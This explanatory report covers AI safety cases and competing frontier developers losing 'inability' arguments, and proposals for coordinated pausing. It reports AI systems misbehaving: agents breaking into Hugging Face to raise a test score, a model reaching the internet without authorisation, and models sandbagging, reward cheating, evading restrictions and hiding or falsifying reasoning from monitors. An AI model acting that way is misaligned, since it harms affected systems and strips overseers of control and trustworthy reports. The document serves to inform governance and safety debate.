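# What happens when competing AI developers lose their safety arguments at the same time

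## What an inability argument is and how a developer loses it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before they release a model, they test whether it could contribute to severe harm, such as an attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon. For years, their usual reason for going ahead was that the model was not capable enough to do such damage. That reason weakens as models improve. Because the leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, several of them may lose it at nearly the same time. People disagree about what the companies will do then and what they should do, and much of that disagreement uses terms from safety engineering.

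### Safety cases and four ways to argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and aerospace and car companies later took it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI. In this version, the developer sets an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence, and states the conditions under which all of this holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

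*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible reasons for considering an AI system safe into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument holds that it could not cause one given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument holds that it could cause one but will reliably behave as intended. A deference argument holds that it is safe because a credible AI adviser judges it to be. The paper compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk, may be in jail, or may be firmly committed to obeying the law. If none of these is true, the owner can hire a security firm and rely on its manager's judgment that the diamond is safe.

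Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as their systems grew stronger. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence about weak systems but a poor basis for arguments about powerful ones. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Developers could therefore foresee from the start that they would lose the inability argument, but not when.

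### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, produced the paper with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute.

The argument starts by naming the harm that releasing the model must not cause, in this case unacceptable cyber risk. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues declined to give a number, arguing that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to one.

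Next the developer models how the harm would happen, specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the model could raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. The scenario is deliberately modest because a model that cannot help with the easiest route to serious harm is unlikely to help with harder ones.

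Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so the developer picks proxy tasks that call for the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One set of challenges covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. One source is Cybench, a public collection of 40 such challenges. Ideally, the evaluators set a pass mark by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet search and seeing which scores separate the two groups.

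Then the evaluators test the model and have to try hard to make it succeed. They refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on worked solutions, until more effort brings little improvement.

If the model still scores below the apprentice mark, the developer infers that it cannot do the proxy tasks at apprentice level, so it cannot lift the non-expert to that level, and this route to harm is therefore not a serious concern. Once the developer has repeated the exercise for the other routes, it concludes that the risk from familiar kinds of attack is acceptable. Wholly new kinds of attack cannot be tested for in advance, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's readiness to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives not to take a model offline.

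Any link in this chain can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly. A hostile state may use private data on software flaws to get better results from the model than the evaluators did. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. New scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can raise its abilities after testing. These failures are possible because, as Clymer and colleagues stress, a developer can show that a model has a capability by having it perform the task, but a failed attempt may only mean that nobody asked in the right way.

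A margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, keeps small errors in an inability argument's chain of reasoning from mattering. As the margin narrows, those errors all start to matter at once. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short summary of the cyber template, says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, even before they reach it. It is hard to say how far confidence should fall. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied an established assurance method to a cyber inability argument and found it challenging to quantify confidence in the argument.

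Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make the more basic complaint that AI safety cases rest on the developer having looked for problems at the time of release and found none. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights only add to that. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a developer whose tests are no longer reassuring has little else to support its safety case.

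### When the argument is lost

Developers' safety policies turn all this into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must put stronger protections in place. The most important policy for the examples below is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised seven times by the end of May 2026. Much of the confusion about who has "crossed" which threshold comes from mixing up three different events.

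One is saturation, when a test becomes too easy to be informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February, reports a score of about 100% on Cybench and concludes that the company's existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. A developer who used Cybench tasks to fill in the 2024 template today would get no reassurance from them. But a perfect score on practice challenges does not show that a model can attack a defended network, and a developer can still argue inability from other evidence.

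Anthropic did this for the same model on a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant short tasks, but Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold, largely because none of 16 surveyed employees thought it could do the whole job. Some thought that powerful enough scaffolding might already bring it close. The outside evaluator METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's claim rested primarily on this survey. The employees know something about the model from using it every day, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders cannot rerun their impressions as they could rerun a test.

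A developer loses its inability argument when it can no longer rule out that its model has the dangerous capability, even if no one has proved that the capability exists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections unless the company had shown that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Several other companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the news agency AAP.

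A developer can also lose an inability argument when its model demonstrates the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases turned such flaws into working attacks. In an external test, it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The simulated networks had weak security, which limits what this test shows, but nobody could still argue that the model lacked serious offensive skill.

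The same document shows that a developer can be less certain about one kind of harm than another in the same model. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, and applied its protections regardless. A company can demonstrate a cyber capability on real software and then report the flaws for repair, but it cannot have someone build a biological weapon to demonstrate that capability. Short of a catastrophe, a developer may therefore never get a firmer answer about biology than "cannot rule out."

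Developers also exercise judgement in wording the threshold. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of its threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to the relevant attackers. It said that this reading missed the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text, which it did the next month. The explanation is reasonable, since almost every useful model would cross a threshold that counted any gain in general productivity. But the company making the inability argument also decides what the model must be unable to do. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling its judgement that its newer model, Mythos 5, remained below this threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models.

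### Why safeguards are harder to argue for

A developer that has lost an inability argument can instead argue that the model has the capability but safeguards stop people from using it for harm. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this safeguards argument is mostly a control argument, though it is partly a trustworthiness argument when the safeguard is training the model to refuse.

After the move, the developer must still show that users are unable to get around the protections, using the same sort of red team (people who play the attacker) and the same sort of proxy tasks. It also takes on new burdens. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described filters that check requests and answers as they pass, wider monitoring, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and rapid repairs when someone finds one. It expected people to keep finding new ways around them. The developer must therefore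 keep renewing the argument, which depends on how well staff respond to future workarounds as well as on the model's current behaviour.

This kind of safeguards argument also depends on keeping the model's weights secret, and it is sound only against the attackers it covers. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government, and a policy revision that same month excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its standard had to cover.

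A safeguards claim is harder for outsiders to check than an inability claim. An inability claim is about the model alone, so an evaluator with good access can test it, and a true one holds wherever the model is run, at least until someone improves the model. A safeguards claim depends on one company's filters, security and staff, so an outsider has to see far more of the company to check it, including things it has good reason to keep from its rivals. Two developers with equally capable models may also have very unequal safeguards, and neither can easily prove to the other how good its own are.

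### What a joint pause would stop

A joint pause is an agreement between competing developers to stop or delay work on their models. Pacing is a milder version that slows the work without stopping it. Either can apply to training new models, releasing them to customers, or internal use, which is a developer's own use of an unreleased model, including for AI research.

An agreement that covered only release would leave each company free to use its strongest model to build the next one. The case of Mythos Preview shows why this matters. Anthropic opened the model to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available and would give it only to selected partners for defensive security work. This was one company's decision rather than a joint pause, but Anthropic kept using the model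 internally and developing later ones while it held back general release. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI help. Anthropic estimated that the model sped up its overall research progress by less than a factor of two, because computing power and other limits remain.

People disagree about what will happen when several competing developers can no longer say that their models are too weak to do serious harm. One view is that the companies will hold back, because facing the same problem at the same time gives them a reason to stop together that none of them had alone. Another is that they will lower their standards, since each can point to rivals who are releasing models on no better evidence. Others think that the companies cannot settle the matter among themselves and that governments will have to step in. Some hold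 that no collective slowdown will come, or that none should.

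## How close together the leading developers have lost their inability arguments

All four views assume that several companies will lose their inability arguments at about the same time. The companies' announcements since 2025 support this assumption best for biological weapons, less clearly for cyberattacks, and hardly at all so far for automated AI research. The dates need careful reading because each company sets its own thresholds and decides when to announce that it can no longer rule out a capability.

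### Biological weapons

Anthropic moved first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need those protections but that a model in the near future might. Anthropic said that switching them on early let it test and refine them before they became necessary, and it left itself free to relax them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

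OpenAI followed eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out computer tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's scaling policy, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and applied the label as a precaution. The next month, OpenAI also classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High and gave the same explanation.

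Google followed on 1 August with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google uses two thresholds, while the others use one. A "critical capability level" is the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. A lower "alert threshold" prompts closer study. Google found that Deep Think's knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, and that it needed more research to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, it added protections and justified the release with an internal safety case, so outsiders could see that Google had switched to a safeguards argument but could not inspect it.

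That makes three companies in about ten weeks. But Google withdrew its finding in November, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the critical level. The report placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, although that model did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory biology questions.

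Google had changed the definition in between. In August, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, the model's help had to lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Google's testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved such actors time and left out details they would need, but Google kept the protections in place anyway. There is a good case for the new wording, since the policy exists to prevent harm. Still, a company that can regain an inability argument partly by redefining the threshold has lost it in a weaker sense than a company whose model has broken into real software.

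OpenAI's date is also inexact because, on the company's own tests of dangerous capabilities, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without the High label. The main change in July was in the company's judgement. Developers have a practical reason to time such judgements. If a company's policy requires protections for any model it cannot clear, admitting doubt is much easier once the protections are ready. Anthropic's announcement may also have made it easier for the other two companies to follow, which would partly explain why the three dates are close together.

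xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to place on this timeline. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, describes an approach based on evaluating how its models behave and adding safeguards against malicious use and loss of control. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from the following April, also assesses what the model could do in biology, chemistry and related fields, in cybersecurity and in manipulation. A company that manages risk mainly through its models' behaviour may never announce that it has stopped relying on their inability to justify release.

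Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's entry. Anyone could download that model's weights, and a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on filters and monitoring. If Meta had lost the inability argument for such a model, it would have had little choice but to stop publishing weights. The comparison lists no biological or chemical tests for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so DeepSeek had made no public inability argument that it could lose.

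### Cyberattacks

Google was the first of the three to report a warning sign here. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold by the summer of 2025, and Deep Think reached it too. Google's hardest challenges at the time were set at the level of an experienced security professional. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 in August, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November. By then Google had written a harder set of 13. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these from start to finish, which helped Google conclude that the model had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came to the same conclusion in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. A developer can therefore keep making an inability argument after its models saturate a test, as long as it can write a harder one.

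OpenAI gave up the argument that same month, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later, in April, with working attacks on real software. The two events differ in kind, because OpenAI was applying a label while Anthropic was describing flaws that other companies then had to repair.

In mid-August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model's cyber capabilities had reached Critical, the level above High, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By 1 September, less than three weeks later, OpenAI had announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest cyber capabilities at first limited to trusted testers, according to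 Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In biology, OpenAI had twice issued a High label without definitive evidence either way.

On 30 September, Google decided to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public and give it first to selected cyber defenders and partners (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). This is weaker evidence of a lost argument than OpenAI's statement about Astra, because a company can restrict a model without having concluded that it crossed a threshold. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each held back a model, or part of one, within six months.

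Developers' thresholds may be converging. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among its member companies on the core cyber thresholds. Agreement on the kind of harm that matters would make it easier to compare when developers lose their inability arguments in the future, though each company would still evaluate its own model.

### Automated AI research

The companies have mostly published judgements that their models fall short here, but on increasingly weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a staff survey. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. That is further from full automation than it sounds, because people can still choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to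 try next while a model writes nearly all the code.

In August, Anthropic's position on its most capable models was that no pause would be required if the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its safety argument for these models therefore already depends partly on safeguards.

Google's position has shifted less. In November 2025 it found Gemini 3 Pro substantially below the alert threshold on a set of research engineering tasks. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used what it calls a holistic assessment and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work are being automated while humans remain involved. This resembles Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, which sped up individual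 staff far more than overall progress.

OpenAI did not class ChatGPT agent as High for AI self-improvement in July 2025, but that is little evidence about the much stronger models OpenAI has built since. The companies also define this danger differently. Anthropic asked whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. Google has separate levels for accelerating research and for automating it, so a model that sped up every researcher without replacing any could meet one of Google's thresholds but not Anthropic's.

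The table counts the months from the first announcement in each domain that a developer could no longer rule the capability out.

| Domain | Developer | What it announced | Date | Months after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic | Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, capability not ruled out | May 2025 | 0 |
| Biology | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution | July 2025 | 2 |
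| Biology | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the alert threshold, critical level undecided (ruled out in November 2025) | August 2025 | 2 |
| Cyber | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | February 2026 | 0 |
| Cyber | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws in real software | April 2026 | 2 |
| Cyber | OpenAI | Astra reaches Critical | September 2026 | 7 |
| Cyber | Google | Gemini 4 Argon limited to selected defenders and partners | September 2026 | 8 |
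| AI research | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent not classed as High | July 2025 | no loss announced |
| AI research | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 judged below the threshold | February 2026 | no loss announced |
| AI research | Google | No significant end-to-end acceleration from Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | no loss announced |

Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice during the period the table covers. It sharpened its critical capability levels in September 2025 and introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains in April 2026, according to a later addition to the September announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). An analysis of the second revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

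### How far apart the models are

Scores on general benchmarks give a rough check that does not depend on anyone's thresholds. The Deep Think card's comparison from July 2025 includes Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored 20.3%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and xAI's Grok 4 25.4%. All three scored between 88% and 92% on a mathematics competition. Deep Think is in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has extra training and works on several hypotheses at once. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, so Google's two models were further apart on that test than the three companies' ordinary models were.

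Google published these figures in a document about its own product, and general scores are only loosely related to skills such as growing a virus. Still, the figures suggest that xAI's models were about as capable as the models that other companies were giving precautionary labels.

The order among the leaders also changes quickly. In August 2026, the technology columnist Siegler wrote that Google had fallen behind again, after some people had feared it was pulling away for good (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). Six weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Google's model was level with OpenAI's on those benchmarks. At the end of October, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another Google model had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5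 on a key index.

A short lag in time can still mean a sizeable gap in ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If ability doubles every T months, a developer that is m months behind has 2^(−m/T) of the leader's ability. With an eight-month doubling time, a developer has about 84% of the leader's ability if it is two months behind and about 59% if it is six months behind. If the doubling time fell to four months, a six-month lag would leave it with about 35%. Faster progress therefore brings threshold crossings closer together in time, but it also means that a company that accepts a given delay falls further behind in ability.

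Open-weight models, the best of which come mostly from Chinese companies, have trailed the leading closed models by months rather than years. Because safeguards do not carry over to downloaded copies, the leading companies' precautions with their own models provide protection only for as long as that lag lasts.

### Why the leaders stay close

Much of the method for building these models is public. Google builds its Gemini models on the transformer, a design that its researchers published in 2017 and that OpenAI and Anthropic also use. The Deep Think card cites published papers for the transformer and for mixture-of-experts, a later refinement that passes each piece of text through only part of the network. The companies also share a main training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives rewards for success.

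The leaders can also buy much the same computing power. Google trains on its own chips, called TPUs, but also rents them to Anthropic, and OpenAI relies largely on Nvidia chips that any rich company can order. OpenAI and Anthropic also share two large investors, Microsoft and Amazon, as Siegler points out.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading companies, taking with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which expensive experiments failed. Even when nobody moves, developers who hear that a rival has made something work learn that the approach is worth the cost.

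Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring a weaker developer close to a model that it can query, but it does little to help anyone pass the leader. It also requires access to the stronger model, so the more the leading companies keep their best models to themselves, the less distillation narrows the gap between developers.

### What unreleased models hide

The comparisons above cover only models that the companies chose to describe. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, so the April date in the table is at least six weeks late. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it was noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.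 Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the normal course of research.

The fullest account of the models Anthropic and OpenAI have not released is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

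The sources' reasons have more to do with control than with weapons thresholds. They described models that are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at collecting rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have long checked models by reading the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering, but the sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Both companies had already lost the inability argument. If this account is right, some of their own staff now also doubt the control and trustworthiness arguments that were supposed to replace it.

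The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried about a project are more likely than contented colleagues to talk to a reporter about it. Some of the account has stronger support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, so it is hard to doubt that the internal models are well ahead. Neither company denied the gap in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed the part of the story about postponed releases and a training delay, but that does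 not amount to agreeing that the models cannot be controlled.

Mills wrote about two companies, and it is unknown how Google's internal models compare with theirs. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in October was over a model that Anthropic had already released. The gap between the companies' strongest internal systems could be much smaller or much larger than the gap in the public rankings, and a company deciding whether to hold back would have to guess which.

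## The case that a shared loss makes joint restraint possible

A frontier developer that stops work alone risks falling behind. OpenAI paused the training of its top models in September 2026, and its leaders later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Supporters of joint restraint think that companies unwilling to take that risk alone might stop together, and that losing their safety arguments at the same time gives them a chance to do so.

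### Why losing the argument together might help

Many people inside the companies already want a collective slowdown. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted over 1,100 signatures on the 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. The signers argue that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can control them, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

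Developers keep their relative positions if they all pause for the same length of time, whereas one that pauses alone for six months can fall well behind an equal rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This reasoning covers only companies that take part, and each of them could still gain by secretly continuing development, so it does not show that a joint pause would last.

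A joint pause was feasible in this sense even before any developer lost its inability argument, the argument that its model is too weak to do serious harm. The shared loss gives each company its own reason to stop. As long as one developer can still show that its model is too weak, a joint pause would require it to give up sales because of a rival's problem. Amodei's account of how he changed his mind fits this. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says slowing down to study their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argues that today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them.

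Companies in the same position also have to explain to the public why it is safe to go on. None of them can answer that its model is too weak, and a company that refuses to join a pause has to explain what it knows that the others do not. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggested that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and a critic of slowing down, added to the pressure by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

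The companies still need a moment to stop, and one event can provide it for all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to raise their score. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

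The evidence that an incident can move the companies toward joint restraint is stronger than the evidence that losing an inability argument can. After their biology warnings in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still released their models, with added protections. The chief executives began talking about a common slowdown only after a break-in, which showed how their models behave as well as what they can do. A shared loss may make companies more willing to stop together and still not be enough to make them do so.

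### The coordinated pausing scheme

Lawfare, a legal affairs site, says the most developed proposal for a pause comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, meaning that it turns out to have a sufficiently dangerous capability, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on the market, and holds back related research.
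3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. They may hear of it from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the danger threshold, so that a model may have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

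Under this scheme, a pause is triggered only when someone discovers a capability, which is a stricter condition than losing an inability argument. OpenAI's precautionary High label for ChatGPT agent probably would not have triggered a pause, but Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on real software might have.

Alaga and Schuett expected a pause to give safety researchers time to study real models that pose real dangers. They also expected the scheme to give each company a reason to help its rivals pass, for instance by sharing safety research, because one company's failure would stop everyone. They admitted that these benefits were plausible but unproven, since nobody had tried it. The scheme could also backfire if a leading company triggered a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or a trailing one did so to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during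 the pause, and capabilities could then jump when large training runs resumed.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What holds developers to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
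| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties, which the developers police themselves | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor, under its agreement with each developer | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The law, which a regulator enforces with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least and thought that governments should eventually require pauses by law. In the meantime they favoured the mutual auditor, which they thought best balanced what would be good for society with what companies might accept. They knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. The legal risk also depends on the version of pausing, because competition law treats a binding agreement between rivals differently from separate decisions.

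Developers have since tried some of this. The leading companies now routinely test for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed training on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model accessed the internet without authorisation, and that Anthropic has put off starting to train its next model until at least January. But OpenAI was responding to its own model, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Neither case tests the third step, which makes the scheme joint because it requires a company to stop when a rival's model fails.

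*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. This comes closer to the required version, but Alaga and Schuett would also stop a model's training, not just take it off the market.

### Amodei's plan

In his essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

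He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its work, similar to what an employee has. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

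Companies can take the first step without waiting for any government, and Anthropic committed to it in Amodei's essay. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. This could reduce one obstacle to a joint pause, which is that no company knows how strong its rivals' unreleased models are. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post from the same day as the essay, in which Altman called the step "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. If both companies follow through with the same evaluator, they will have much of what mutual auditing requires. However, the role Amodei describes for evaluators does not include ordering a pause.

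Companies could also begin the second step on their own, but Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The third step is up to governments, and it limits how long the others can last. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects that had not slowed down pull ahead.

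Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. This criticism is fair if the evaluators are meant to enforce rules, but it matters less if their main job is to tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises, which rivals would need to know under any agreement.

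Karpf also argues that nobody can rely on Amodei's moral concern while his company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks it would also help the leading companies strategically. Companies are more likely to keep to a joint pause that suits them, but their interest in it is also a reason not to let them write the terms alone.

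### OpenAI's memo

In June 2026, when Anthropic called for the option of a pause, OpenAI was still arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that the companies themselves would share. Their OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that building smarter AI is still imperative, but that companies should limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

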